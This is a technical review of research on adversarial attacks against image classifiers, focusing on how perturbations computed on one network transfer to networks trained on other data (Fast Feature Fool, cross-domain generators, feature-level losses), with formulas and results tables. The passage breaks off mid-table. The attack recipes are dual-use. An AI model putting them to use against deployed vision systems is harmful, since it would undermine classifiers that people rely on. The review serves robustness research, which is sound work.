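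*Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the clearest and simplest case of two models learning the same thing. It shows two logistic regressions, which are linear classifiers, trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s. Their weights look much alike, so they have similar adversarial examples. The error of a logistic regression has no separate local minima where training could settle, so similar data lead to similar weights. This is not guaranteed for deep networks, and both subsets came from the same domain, so the example does not test transfer across domains.

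### Does moving one network's features move the other's?

In *Disrupting Adversarial Transferability in Deep Neural Networks* (2021), Wiedeman and Wang tested the link between similar features and transferable attacks by making the features less similar. They trained pairs of networks on MNIST's handwritten digits and compared the activations in a late layer. The average correlation was near 0.975 for both clean and attacked images. It stayed high regardless of the distance between the two networks' weights, and that distance was unrelated to how well attacks transferred.

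Wiedeman and Wang then trained new pairs of networks with an extra penalty on correlation between the two networks' late features. Attacks transferred considerably less often, while accuracy on clean digits hardly changed. The benefit was smaller for larger perturbations. Because the researchers changed the correlation themselves, this is better evidence than observing that similar networks share failures. The experiment also shows that MNIST has at least two sufficient sets of features, which ordinary training does not find separately.

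In a further experiment, Wiedeman and Wang varied how many layers two networks shared. They built an autoencoder, which compresses an image and then reconstructs it, with two parallel paths through its middle. In the basic version, each path had six layers, and the paths shared all but the middle two. An attack on both paths at once became less effective when four layers were separate, and even less effective when all six were. The shared layers included the last ones as well as the first, so the result can't be attributed to early features. All these networks also processed the same images for the same purpose.

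The feature shift has to reach the victim network through the pixels. Gupta and colleagues show what would happen otherwise by adding the same fixed vector directly to the features of two networks. If the second network's features are a random rotation of the first's, the vector harms the second network only half the time. For H features, its typical effect there is about √(2/(πH)) of its effect on the first network, or 3.5% when H is 512.

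Gupta and colleagues tested whether attacks transfer among ten ResNet-18 networks that differed only in their random seed. The networks were trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Perturbations of the pixels worked about as well on other networks as on those used to compute them, or slightly worse. Perturbations of the features mostly failed to transfer, except for some at layer 1. The researchers suggest that the networks' features have diverged less at that depth. This gives some support to the claim that networks share early-layer features, at least when they have the same architecture and training data.

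### The theory linking feature reuse to attack transfer

Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried to prove in *Uncovering the Connections Between Adversarial Transferability and Knowledge Transferability* that models whose knowledge is reusable also share adversarial examples, and vice versa. They compared a source model f_S with a target model f_T on the target's images. Knowledge transfers well if an affine function g of f_S's outputs (weighted sums plus constants) can accurately predict the target's labels.

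They measure attack transfer with two quantities. For an attack computed on f₁ and applied to f₂,

α₁ = (change in f₂'s output under f₁'s attack) ÷ (change in f₂'s output under f₂'s own attack),

averaged over images, with the same budget for both attacks. A value of 1 means that the borrowed attack is as damaging as one made with full access.

The second quantity, α₂, concerns the direction of the shifts that the attack causes in each model's output. For a pair of images, there is an angle between the two shifts in f₁'s output and another between the two shifts in f₂'s output. α₂² is the product of the cosines of these angles, averaged over many pairs. A high value means that the shifts in the two models change direction together from one image to the next.

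The main theorem relates these quantities to the models' gradients, which describe how their outputs respond to each pixel:

min over g of ‖∇f₁ − ∇(g∘f₂)‖ = √(1 − T) · ‖∇f₁‖.

The left side is the smallest mismatch between f₁'s outputs and an affine function of f₂'s outputs. T lies between 0 and 1 and depends on extended versions of α₁ and α₂, which cover the strongest attack on f₁, the strongest attack at right angles to it, and so on. If T is 1, f₂ responds to every small perturbation just as f₁ does, up to the affine function. A second theorem connects matching gradients to matching outputs, and a third allows for errors in the target model's own predictions.

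The proofs assume a perturbation small enough for the first-order approximation to hold, and they limit its total length rather than the change to each pixel. They also assume that the difference between the fitted models is smooth. In the second theorem, the distribution of images can differ slightly between the two sides of each bound.

The theory is of limited use for the early-layer explanation, partly because it requires the function g to be affine. The 2014 networks instead trained several nonlinear layers on top of the copied ones, so a layer can be general in the 2014 sense without meeting the theory's condition.

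The bounds are also much weaker in the direction the explanation relies on, from reusable features to transferable attacks. In that direction, the bound on the squared gradient mismatch contains a factor of 3n, where n is the number of input values. For a 224-by-224 colour image, 3n is about 450,000, so a close match between two models' outputs guarantees very little about their gradients. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that they gave up some tightness to state the theorem more simply.

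Another difficulty is that the theorems tie the reuse of f_S to attacks computed on the target and tried on the source, but a real attacker does the opposite. A theorem in the appendix covers the attacker's direction. It shows that good reuse implies transferable attacks if the target has at least as many outputs as the source. If the target has fewer, the theorem shows only that transferable attacks imply good reuse. An ImageNet surrogate has 1,000 outputs and a digit classifier has ten, so the theorem does not imply that the surrogate's attacks will work on the digit classifier.

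An example shows how this argument can fail. Suppose the surrogate has two outputs, 10x₁ and x₂, and the victim has only x₂. Reuse is perfect, since the victim's output is one of the surrogate's. But if the attacker can move the input by a total length of ε, the most effective attack on the surrogate changes only x₁, which leaves the victim's output unchanged.

Attacks can also transfer between models that don't compute similar features. In an example from the paper, f_T(x) = x², while f_S(x) is x² for positive x and −x² for negative x. On inputs between −1 and 1, attacks always transfer and α₁ is 1, yet no affine function turns one model into the other. Only α₂, which reflects the direction in which the outputs move, shows the mismatch, with a value of 0. Fooling rates and accuracy after attack measure how often an attack succeeds but not this direction, so a successful transfer attack is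 weak evidence that two networks compute similar features.

The experiments on images give the theory mixed support. In one, Liang and colleagues trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each could be adapted to STL-10, another set of small photographs. They then computed attacks on a ResNet-18 trained on STL-10 and tested them on the five CIFAR-10 models. The two ResNets adapted best, with accuracies of 76.60% and 77.92%, and had the highest α₁, at 0.538 and 0.614. The other three had accuracies between 28.30% and 55.09% and α₁ between 0.324 and 0.346. However, the ResNets also shared their basic design with the attacked model, and that similarity, rather than reusable knowledge, could explain the gap.

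Another experiment is closer to a cross-domain attack. The victim was a ResNet-18 that classified only vehicles from STL-10, and the five surrogates were trained on subsets of CIFAR-10 with different proportions of animals and vehicles.

| Similarity of surrogate's training images to victim's | Accuracy after adapting the surrogate to the victim's task | α₁ | α₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 45.00% | 0.310 | 0.146 |
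| 25% | 45.68% | 0.318 | 0.305 |
| 50% | 59.09% | 0.338 | 0.355 |
| 75% | 71.62% | 0.337 | 0.312 |
| 100% | 81.84% | 0.358 | 0.357 |

Liang and colleagues read these figures as confirming their prediction, because the surrogates that adapted best also made the most transferable attacks. But the effect on α₁ is very small. Accuracy rose by nearly 37 points from the first row to the last while α₁ rose by only 0.048, and they report a correlation of −0.06 between α₁ and the adapted models' loss.

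The small slope is compatible with the early-feature explanation in one respect, because most of the transfer did not depend on learning the same kinds of object. Even the attack from the surrogate with no overlap did 31% of the damage that an attack computed on the victim itself would have done. The networks could have shared simple features found in all small photographs, but what they shared could also have come from their common architecture, which the experiment held fixed.

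### How a perturbation changes with depth

The explanation also requires a small shift in the early features to survive the victim's later layers. Rothauge, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Residual Networks as Nonlinear Systems*, followed perturbations through ResNets with 56 and 110 layers, trained on CIFAR-10. These networks consist of residual units, each of which adds its input to its own computed output. A unit's Jacobian has a set of special directions, and it stretches or shrinks a perturbation along direction k by a factor σₖ. If αₖ is the part of the perturbation that lies along direction k, the size after the unit is

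√(α₁²σ₁² + α₂²σ₂² + …).

Most of the factors were 1, so much of a perturbation can pass through a unit at its original size.

Rothauge and colleagues compared one-step adversarial perturbations with random ones of the same size. Both mostly grew through the first two of the network's three stages, but the adversarial ones grew faster. In the last stage, the random perturbations shrank, while the adversarial ones grew sharply just before the output, even though the number of directions the network stretched was falling at that point. The adversarial perturbations grew because, unlike the random ones, they had lined up with the direction that the last unit stretches most.

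Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, found similar growth in Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier. They trained a network to clean attacked images by restoring the original pixels. At a perturbation budget of 16, this reduced the average pixel error from 0.0437 to 0.0164, on a scale of 0 to 1, but the classifier's accuracy fell from 14.4% to 13.8%. They measured the error at each layer by dividing the size of the change in the features by the size of the features themselves. The error left after cleaning grew from layer to layer, and near the output it was almost as large as without cleaning.

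They then trained another denoiser to restore the classifier's output scores instead of the pixels. The denoised images had more pixel error than the attacked ones, but accuracy rose to 69.2%. A perturbation's size at the input is evidently a poor guide to its size at the output, because later layers amplify some directions and suppress others.

*Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2018) shows feature maps from the middle of a network trained on ImageNet, in which an attacked image produces strong activations in areas that contain nothing relevant.

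More recently, Yun, Masukawa and colleagues (2025) found in *A Few Large Shifts* that the growth is usually concentrated in one step. They tested four networks on each of three image collections and compared the mean squared change in the features before and after each stage. For every step, they set a limit based on harmless alterations such as cropping, flipping and random noise. Attacked images exceeded the limit at one or more steps in 87.51% of cases, compared with 3.57% for harmlessly altered images. On average, the largest step accounted for 70.17% of the total amplification.

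| Image collection | ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 | VGG-11 and VGG-13 |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Last features to output scores | Last features to output scores |
| CIFAR-100 | Third to fourth stage | Fourth to fifth stage |
| ImageNet | Third to fourth stage | Input to first stage |

*Most frequent location of the largest step, from Yun and colleagues.*

In ten of the twelve combinations, the largest step was late in the network. The two exceptions are ImageNet VGG networks, a family that cross-domain studies often use. However, the first step compares pixel values with feature values, so part of its ratio may reflect the scale of the first layer's output.

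The early-feature explanation needs only a small early shift that later layers enlarge, so late growth in the perturbation doesn't by itself contradict it. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) traces the weakness to the early layers. Retraining only the late layers on adversarial images failed to make a network robust, and the features of attacked images differed substantially from those of normal images at every level. On this view, the early layers produce features that never occur in ordinary images, and the late layers can't handle them well.

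A more serious limitation for cross-domain attacks is that Rothauge and colleagues and Yun and colleagues computed each perturbation on the same network in which they measured its growth. The gradient passes through all of that network's layers, so the attack finds the directions that the later layers stretch most. A cross-domain surrogate has different later layers from the victim's, and a feature-level attack doesn't use even the surrogate's later layers. The perturbation may still line up with the directions that the victim's later layers stretch most, either by luck or because the early features constrain what later layers can do, but these measurements give no reason to assume that it will.

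Liao and colleagues partly tested this by also attacking Inception v3 with perturbations computed mainly to fool Inception v4, another ImageNet classifier. The first denoiser removed a similar share of the pixel error, reducing it from 0.0451 to 0.0181, but this time accuracy improved from 41.0% to 55.7%. The remaining perturbation did less damage than when the attack was computed for Inception v3 itself, even though both networks had learned the same task from the same photographs.

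### Enough to change the label

The effect of borrowed perturbations also depends more on the budget. Attacks computed on Inception v3 itself reduced its accuracy from 76.7% to 14.5% at a budget of 4, and raising the budget to 16 made almost no difference. Attacks computed on Inception v4 reduced it to 61.2% at a budget of 4 and 41.0% at 16. The first-order formula would predict this if only part of the borrowed perturbation acts on the victim's margin, since the attacker would then need a larger perturbation to reduce the margin by the same amount.

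The victim's own margins matter just as much. Zhang and colleagues' attack greatly reduced a bird classifier's accuracy but barely affected a digit classifier's, and the formula allows several explanations. The digit classifier may have early features that correlate poorly with the surrogate's, or a head that gives the disturbed features little weight. It may also have wide margins, since ten digits are easier to separate than many similar species of bird. Accuracy after attack combines all of these effects, so separating them would require recording the shift in the victim's early features and comparing it with the margin on each image.

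Some images are so close to the decision boundary that random noise changes their labels, as in the noise control on VGG-19. A cross-domain perturbation could change the same labels even if the two networks shared no features.

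## The first attacks tested on models trained on other images

Before 2017, researchers had mostly tested transfer between models trained on the same image collection or on separate parts of it. In *Fast Feature Fool*, Mopuri, Garg and Babu (2017) took a perturbation computed on an ImageNet classifier and tried it on a network trained to recognise places. Two years later, Naseer and colleagues attacked ImageNet classifiers with a generator trained against a chest X-ray model. *Fast Feature Fool* tests the early-feature explanation more directly, because its attack uses no labels and targets only a network's features.

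### The data-dependent baseline

Mopuri, Garg and Babu compared their attack with the universal perturbation of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, which needs suitable photographs. The algorithm starts with a blank pattern v and goes through a set of images one at a time. If the classifier still gives image x its original label when v is added, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that pushes x + v across a decision boundary. It adds that change to v, then trims v to fit the perturbation budget. It repeats its pass through the set until v fools a chosen share of the images.

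Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues used 10,000 ImageNet images, an average of ten per class, and a budget of 10. On new images, the pattern changed the label in 93.3% of cases for CaffeNet (a near copy of AlexNet), 78.3% for VGG-16 and 78.9% for GoogLeNet. On GoogLeNet, the pattern shifted most classes to one of a few dominant labels, which nobody had chosen in advance.

### How Fast Feature Fool works

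Fast Feature Fool needs the surrogate's weights but no pictures to practise on. It feeds the perturbation δ to the network as if it were an image and searches for the δ that minimises

Loss(δ) = −log( l̄₁(δ) × l̄₂(δ) × … × l̄_K(δ) ), with every value of δ between −10 and 10.

Here l̄ᵢ(δ) is the mean of all activations in convolutional layer i, taken after the step that sets negative sums to zero, and K is the number of convolutional layers. In GoogLeNet, whose layers form branching blocks, the attack uses the output of each block and the convolutional layers outside the blocks. The minus sign turns the search for large activations into a minimisation. The logarithm avoids handling extremely small products, and it also turns the product into a sum:

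Loss(δ) = −(log l̄₁ + log l̄₂ + … + log l̄_K).

Doubling the mean activation of any one layer therefore lowers the loss by log 2, or about 0.69. If the attack maximised the sum of the activations instead, it could focus on the layer with the largest values and neglect the others. Mopuri, Garg and Babu found that maximising the product gave stronger perturbations than maximising the sum.

The search starts from random noise and adjusts δ a little at each step, clipping any value that passes the limit. Many values soon reach ±10, where further pushes in the same direction have no effect, so the procedure shrinks the pattern to half its range every 300 steps. The search takes one or two minutes per network, while the data-dependent method takes one to four hours. It is not strictly data-free, because Mopuri, Garg and Babu used 1,000 held-out images to decide which version of the pattern to keep.

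The method also assumes that maximising the network's response to δ alone will produce a strong effect when a victim receives x + δ. For a first-layer filter, the two responses are closely related, because the weighted sum for x + δ is the sum for x plus the sum for δ. This relation is no longer guaranteed once the network sets negative values to zero.

Mopuri, Ganeshan and Babu (2018), in *Generalizable Data-free Objective for Crafting Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, reduced the mismatch by optimising δ on top of random noise with roughly the brightness and range of real photographs, rather than by itself. They also replaced each layer's mean activation with the overall size of its activations (the square root of the sum of squares) and improved the rescaling. With those two changes already in place, adding the noise raised the fooling rate from 45.47% to 63.08% on VGG-16 and from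 58.62% to 71.44% on GoogLeNet.

The 2017 attack had fooling rates from 43.62% for VGG-19 to 81.59% for VGG-F, a smaller network, on the ImageNet networks used to compute it. It averaged 41.31% on other ImageNet architectures. These rates are well above the 8.40% to 12.9% that Mopuri and colleagues later measured on the same five architectures for random noise drawn uniformly between −10 and 10.

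### From ImageNet to Places-205

Mopuri, Garg and Babu computed each perturbation on an ImageNet classifier and applied it to a network of the same architecture trained on Places-205, a collection of photographs sorted into 205 kinds of scene. They used 20,500 test pictures. The fooling rate changed from its ImageNet value by 18.59 points for CaffeNet, 3.96 for VGG-16 and 6.10 for GoogLeNet. For the data-dependent perturbation, the changes were 30.05, 18.89 and 24.50 points. The researchers concluded that their perturbations fool networks trained on other data "equally well".

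An attack whose fooling rate changes little may still have a low rate, because a rate that starts low can't fall as far. The Places-205 rates in the table are estimates, calculated by subtracting each change from the corresponding ImageNet rate. The data-dependent ImageNet rates come from Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues.

| Architecture | Attack | Fooling rate on ImageNet | Change on Places-205 | Rate on Places-205 if it fell |
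|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | Data-dependent | 93.3% | 30.05 | 63.3% |
| CaffeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 80.9% | 18.59 | 62.3% |
| VGG-16 | Data-dependent | 78.3% | 18.89 | 59.4% |
| VGG-16 | Fast Feature Fool | 47.1% | 3.96 | 43.1% |
| GoogLeNet | Data-dependent | 78.9% | 24.50 | 54.4% |
| GoogLeNet | Fast Feature Fool | 56.4% | 6.10 | 50.3% |

The published changes are absolute values, so they don't show whether a rate rose or fell. Mopuri, Garg and Babu say that the data-dependent perturbation lost strength and that their own attack, Fast Feature Fool, dropped on CaffeNet, but they don't give a direction for its changes on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet. If those were also drops, the data-dependent perturbation was still the stronger attack on all three Places networks, although only by about a point on CaffeNet. If Fast Feature Fool's rate on VGG-16 rose by 3.96 points, it reached 51.1%, which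 is still below the data-dependent perturbation's 59.4%. If its rate on GoogLeNet rose by 6.10 points, it reached 62.5%, and Fast Feature Fool was the stronger attack on that network.

A rise in fooling rate is plausible because the Places networks seem easier to fool. When Mopuri, Garg and Babu computed Fast Feature Fool directly on a GoogLeNet trained on Places-205, it fooled that network on 78.08% of images, compared with 56.44% for the ImageNet version. The change in fooling rate therefore reflects both the loss from using a perturbation computed on another network and the difference in how easily the two target networks are fooled. A noise control on the Places networks would have helped to separate these effects, but the paper has none. The CaffeNet comparison is also less direct because the Places target was an AlexNet, which has a slightly different design.

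The claim that Fast Feature Fool loses less of its strength is better supported. Although all three rates fell, it kept 77% to 92% of its ImageNet rate, compared with 68% to 76% for the data-dependent perturbation. This fits the idea that features carry over between photograph collections better than decision boundaries do.

### Changing the practice images

Mopuri, Garg and Babu also ran the data-dependent algorithm with photographs from Places-205 instead of ImageNet, while still computing the perturbations against ImageNet classifiers. The fooling rate on ImageNet images was 73.09% for CaffeNet and only 28.17% for GoogLeNet. For GoogLeNet, switching to Places-205 photographs lowered the fooling rate by about 51 points, roughly twice the drop from applying the original perturbation to a model trained on Places.

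Mopuri and colleagues went further and ran the same algorithm on random noise alone. The resulting pattern fooled GoogLeNet on 10.56% of images, close to the 10.29% they measured for a random perturbation. The algorithm searches for changes that push particular images across a decision boundary, and the changes that work on noise apparently have little effect on photographs.

### Distance is hard to rank

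*Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) reports each victim's fooling rate instead of a change. Its attack builds a universal pattern from small repeated tiles, but the paper also tests an ordinary untiled one, computed on ImageNet networks at a budget of 10. The victims had the same architecture but were trained on Places-365, a scene collection with 365 classes, or on the tiny photographs of CIFAR-10 and its 100-class counterpart, CIFAR-100.

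| Architecture | ImageNet | Places-365 | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 80.30% | 39.14% | 46.52% | 37.81% |
| VGG-19 | 82.44% | not tested | 89.33% | 71.92% |
| DenseNet-121 | 66.05% | not tested | 69.43% | 63.20% |
| MobileNet-v2 | 94.08% | 35.81% | 87.58% | 89.34% |

*Fooling rates of one untiled ImageNet pattern per architecture.*

The networks trained on Places-365 were much harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, but those trained on CIFAR often were not. MobileNet-v2 changed its label on nearly 90% of the CIFAR-100 images but only 36% of the Places-365 images, although Places-365 is closer to ImageNet in image size and detail. The rates near 90% on CIFAR-10 mean almost total failure, because a classifier that gave every perturbed image the same label, out of ten, would change about 90% of its predictions.

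Shared features can't easily explain why the CIFAR networks did so badly while the Places networks did not. Networks for tiny images may be more fragile, and shrinking the pattern to fit those images also changes its texture. The study doesn't report how often random noise of the same size fools these networks, so some of the CIFAR figures could reflect sensitivity to any such disturbance.

### Training a generator against a fixed classifier

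Naseer and colleagues trained a generator network that produces a separate perturbation for each image. Their setup resembles a generative adversarial network, in which a generator and a second network, the discriminator, train against each other. But their discriminator is an ordinary pretrained classifier with fixed weights, so only the generator is trained.

Each round of training has four steps:

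1. The generator G receives a batch of practice images and outputs an altered version of each.
2. The procedure clips every pixel value so that the altered image x′ stays within the budget of the original x.
3. The fixed classifier scores both x and x′, and a loss compares the two sets of scores.
4. The procedure adjusts the generator's weights to raise the loss.

The practice images are unlabelled, so the classifier's prediction for the clean picture serves as the label y. An ImageNet classifier therefore labels every painting with an ImageNet category, even if the category fits badly.

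### The relativistic loss

An ordinary attack of this kind maximises cross-entropy, a standard measure of classification error. If a′ₖ is the classifier's score for label k on the altered image, the cross-entropy is

CE = −log( exp(a′_y) ÷ Σₖ exp(a′ₖ) ).

It is large when the score for y is low compared with the others. The relativistic version also uses the clean image's scores aₖ and replaces each score with its change:

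RCE = −log( exp(a′_y − a_y) ÷ Σₖ exp(a′ₖ − aₖ) ).

Suppose a classifier with three labels scores a clean image at 8, 2 and 1. Early in training, the generator's changes barely affect these scores. Cross-entropy converts them to probabilities, giving the first label 99.7%. The loss then changes by only about 0.003 for each unit change in that label's score, so the generator gets almost no guidance from this image. The relativistic loss uses the differences between the altered and clean images' scores. All three are close to zero, so each label gets a share of about one third, and the loss changes by about 0.67 for each unit change in the first label's score. With 1,000 labels, it would change by about 0.999.

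Naseer and colleagues emphasise that these larger gradients make training more efficient. How each loss weights different images may also matter. Once the classifier clearly rejects the original label, both losses have a rate close to 1. Ordinary cross-entropy therefore draws much of its gradient from images the generator already fools, while the relativistic loss gives nearly equal weight to images the generator has yet to fool. Adam, the training method, partly corrects for the overall size of gradients but not for this imbalance within a batch.

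When the attack was trained on paintings with an ImageNet ResNet-152 as the surrogate, replacing cross-entropy with the relativistic loss raised the fooling rate from 79.21% to 86.95% on VGG-16 and from 66.45% to 75.21% on DenseNet-121. The gain on VGG-19 and SqueezeNet was 7 to 8 points. Naseer and colleagues attribute their cross-domain results to the relativistic loss, which they say gives a signal independent of the practice images. These figures suggest the loss plays a smaller role, since cross-entropy already fooled VGG-16 on almost 80% of images. All the victims in this comparison were ImageNet classifiers, so it does not measure how much the loss helps an X-ray surrogate.

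A supplementary experiment more closely resembles the 2014 split of ImageNet. Naseer and colleagues divided the 1,000 classes into two sets of 500, trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 from scratch on each set, and tested transfer to unseen classes. The relativistic loss again did better than cross-entropy, but a NeurIPS reviewer objected that the researchers had not explained the fundamental reason for the benefit.

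### Results with an ImageNet surrogate

The success rates of about 99% in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* come from this easier setting. The table gives fooling rates on ImageNet classifiers at a perturbation budget of 10.

| Surrogate | Victim | Practised on paintings | Practised on comics | Practised on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | VGG-16 | 99.58% | 99.83% | 99.75% |
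| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 98.97% | 99.56% | 99.44% |
| VGG-16 | ResNet-152 | 47.90% | 58.18% | 52.64% |
| ResNet-152 | VGG-19 | 85.88% | 88.84% | 93.26% |
| ResNet-152 | ResNet-152 | 98.03% | 94.18% | 99.02% |

In the first and last rows, the attacker had full access to the victim. VGG-19 is a slightly deeper version of VGG-16, so the second row is also an easy test. The VGG-16 generators did much worse against ResNet-152 whatever their practice images, and the one trained on comics did better than the one trained on ImageNet. For this attack, the surrogate's architecture mattered far more than the practice images. The older data-dependent perturbation had become far less effective against GoogLeNet when its practice images changed, so how much the practice images matter depends on the attack method.

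Naseer's *Pytorch Implementation of "Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations"* provides pretrained generators for four surrogates, all ImageNet classifiers. Using one to attack another ImageNet classifier repeats the easier test, in which the surrogate and target were trained on the same images.

### Results with a chest X-ray surrogate

For the harder test, Naseer and colleagues trained generators against ChexNet, a DenseNet-121 that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. They trained the generators on about 80,000 paintings, 50,000 comics or 10,000 X-rays. They did not directly use ImageNet labels or an ImageNet classifier, although ChexNet had been initialized with ImageNet weights.

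| Perturbation, budget 10 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 23.59% | 18.06% | 17.05% |
| Generator practised on paintings | 47.12% | 31.52% | 29.00% |
| Generator practised on comics | 48.47% | 33.69% | 31.81% |
| Generator practised on X-rays | 40.81% | 22.00% | 20.53% |

*Fooling rates on ImageNet images, with ChexNet as the surrogate for all three generators.*

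The generators trained on paintings and comics beat Gaussian noise by 12 to 25 points on every victim model, which is good evidence of transfer from an X-ray model to photograph classifiers. The generator trained on X-rays beat the noise by 17 points on VGG-19 but by less than 4 on the other two models. Naseer and colleagues call the X-ray result much better than Gaussian noise, despite the lack of texture in X-rays. ResNet-50's accuracy was 67.72% after the X-ray attack and 70.74% after the noise.

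With 50,000 test images, a 4-point gap is too large to be due to chance in which images were used, but it could still depend on the choice of noise. On VGG-19, Mopuri and colleagues measured a fooling rate of 8.40% for uniform noise, while Naseer and colleagues measured 23.59% for Gaussian noise with the same limit. They may also have used different copies of VGG-19 or prepared the images differently. Because two reasonable noise controls differ by 15 points, the smallest X-ray results are uncertain.

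The generator trained on X-rays had its highest success rates at a perturbation budget of 32. Naseer and colleagues conclude that generators trained on X-rays and comics can reach about 88% and 72%, which matches their results of 88.12% for X-rays on VGG-19 and 71.91% for comics on ResNet-50. At the same budget, Gaussian noise alone fooled VGG-19 on 61.07% of images and ResNet-50 on 47.21%.

Two results are hard to explain by similarity alone. The DenseNet-121 victim has the same architecture as the surrogate, ChexNet, but was the hardest of the three victims to fool. The attacks were also weakest when the generator was trained on X-rays, the kind of image ChexNet was trained on. Paintings and comics contain more varied edges and textures than X-rays, so training on them may push the generator to disturb more of the features that photograph classifiers use, but none of the experiments tests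 this directly.

Transfer was still much weaker than with an ImageNet surrogate. Distance between domains probably accounts for part of the loss, since the X-ray generators were weaker on VGG-19 than the generator trained against ResNet-152, which also has a very different architecture from VGG-19. It is unclear how much of the loss this distance explains. Within ImageNet, changing only the architecture, from VGG-16 to ResNet-152, reduced the fooling rate of the paintings generator from 99.58% to 47.90%. In the CIFAR-10 experiment by Liang and colleagues, the overlap in training images only slightly affected the strength of the attacks.

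### Neither attack isolates a layer

Fast Feature Fool raises the activations of all convolutional layers together, so a successful transfer could come from its effect on the first layer, the last or several combined. When Mopuri and colleagues measured the effect of their improved version at different layers of VGG-16, the change relative to the original activations grew steadily with depth. This growth could have begun with a small early disturbance, as with other attacks measured on their own surrogate, but the loss also acted directly on the later layers.

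Naseer and colleagues train their generator with a loss that depends only on the classifier's final scores, not on any particular layer, so training can exploit features at any depth. Another reviewer asked what kinds of features transferred across domains and noted that the classifier had labelled all the attacked examples "jigsaw puzzle". If the generator had learned to draw something like a jigsaw pattern, its success on other ImageNet classifiers might depend on a late feature for that class as well as on edges and textures. ChexNet has no jigsaw label, so this can't fully explain the results with the X-ray surrogate.

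In one experiment, Mopuri and colleagues attacked a hybrid network that replaces the first learned layers with a scattering transform, a fixed set of wavelet filters computed from a formula. Perturbations from VGG-13, computed with the noise background, fooled the hybrid network on 30.96% of images and an ordinary ResNet-18 on 39.14%. Those from ResNet-18 fooled the hybrid network on 27.82% and VGG-13 on 44.70%. So the attack was weaker when the victim had no learned early filters, but it still worked.

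That result could have different explanations. Wavelet filters respond to oriented edges, much like the filters that networks learn in their first layer, so the hybrid network may have shared early features with the surrogate. The scattering transform also limits how much a small change can grow, which could weaken an attack whatever features the networks share. All these networks classified ImageNet pictures, and the experiment included no noise control for the hybrid network.

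Later attacks achieved higher transfer rates than Fast Feature Fool. One of them, *Transferable Universal Adversarial Perturbations Using Generative Models* (2020), applies the same loss to the first layer alone. Testing how the choice of layer affects transfer requires changing only the layer under attack while keeping the surrogate, victim, practice images and budget fixed.

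## Which depth of the surrogate to attack

If shared early features carry perturbations from one domain to another, attacking the surrogate's early layers should transfer better than attacking its late ones. Zhang et al. and Nakka and Salzmann each tested this by training a separate perturbation generator against each of several layers in one surrogate, then trying all the generators on the same victims. The two teams chose almost the same layer in VGG-16, although one called its features low-level and the other mid-level.

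Attacking middle layers had already proved useful when the surrogate and target were trained on the same images. *Enhancing Adversarial Example Transferability with an Intermediate Level Attack* (Huang, Katsman and colleagues, 2019) starts with an existing adversarial image and uses a loss on one layer of the surrogate to make it transfer better. The method searches for a new image whose change in that layer's activations has the largest possible dot product with the change caused by the first adversarial image. This makes the change larger while roughly keeping its direction.

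The fifth of seven layers tested in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 gave the strongest attack on three other architectures. It left DenseNet-121 with 30.4% accuracy, compared with 35.1% for an ordinary attack with the same number of steps. The seventh layer gave the strongest attack on the ResNet-18. For all four surrogates in the study, the best layer for attacking the surrogate was deeper than the best layer for attacking other networks. The last layers apparently depend more on the details of the particular network, even when every network learns the same labels.

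### Losses that compare features instead of labels

Let f(x) be the activations of one chosen layer for a clean image x, and f(x′) the activations for the altered image x′ after clipping to the perturbation budget. Nakka and Salzmann train a generator to maximise the squared distance between them,

D = ‖f(x) − f(x′)‖²,

which adds up the squared change in every activation. Zhang and colleagues train theirs to minimise the cosine similarity,

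C = f(x) · f(x′) ÷ (‖f(x)‖ ‖f(x′)‖).

Both losses are computed on features, so neither uses the surrogate's labels or later layers. The rest of the procedure follows Naseer and colleagues, with the same generator design and fixed classifier weights.

The two losses can favour different perturbations because squared distance measures the size of any change, while cosine similarity changes only when the activations' relative sizes do. Suppose a layer has two activations, 3 and 4. A perturbation that doubles them to 6 and 8 gives a squared distance of 25 but leaves the cosine similarity at 1. One that swaps them to 4 and 3 gives a squared distance of only 2 but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.96.

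Squaring also favours attacks that concentrate the change in a few activations. One activation that moves by 10 adds 100 to D, while ten activations that each move by 1 add only 10 in total.

Zhang and colleagues add two optional modules to their attack, which they call BIA. The first, random normalisation, deals with differences in brightness and contrast. Pixel values in ImageNet vary about twice as much as those in SVHN, the collection of house-number digits. During training, the module therefore changes both the clean and the altered image to

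RN(x) = σ (x − μ′) ÷ σ′ + μ,

where μ and σ are the usual mean and standard deviation for ImageNet, on a scale of 0 to 1. The module draws μ′ and σ′ at random for each use, with averages of 0.50 and 0.75. Since σ is about 0.225, a typical draw reduces the contrast to 0.3 of its original value. The perturbation shrinks by the same factor, so the generator has to find changes that still disturb the features of a faint picture.

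The second module, domain-agnostic attention, averages the layer's C feature maps into a single map,

A = |sum of the maps| ÷ C,

and multiplies every feature map by A before computing the cosine. Positions where many channels respond then count for more. For a photograph from a collection of car models, the averaged map from an ImageNet VGG-16 picked out the car, and it resembled the map from a network trained on that collection. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that averaging cancels the bias of individual channels towards ImageNet.

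### Results with ImageNet surrogates

Zhang and colleagues attacked the third pooling layer in VGG-16 and VGG-19, the last block of the second of four stages in ResNet-152 (Conv3_8), and the second of four dense blocks in DenseNet-169. They trained the generators on ImageNet with a perturbation budget of 10. Four victim models classified small photographs (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10) or digits (SVHN) into broad categories. Another nine, three for each subject, distinguished bird species, car models or aircraft types.

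With VGG-16 as the surrogate, the basic attack gave very uneven results on the broad categories.

| Victim's domain | Clean accuracy | After attack on final scores | After attack on third pooling layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.78% | 66.41% | 57.38% |
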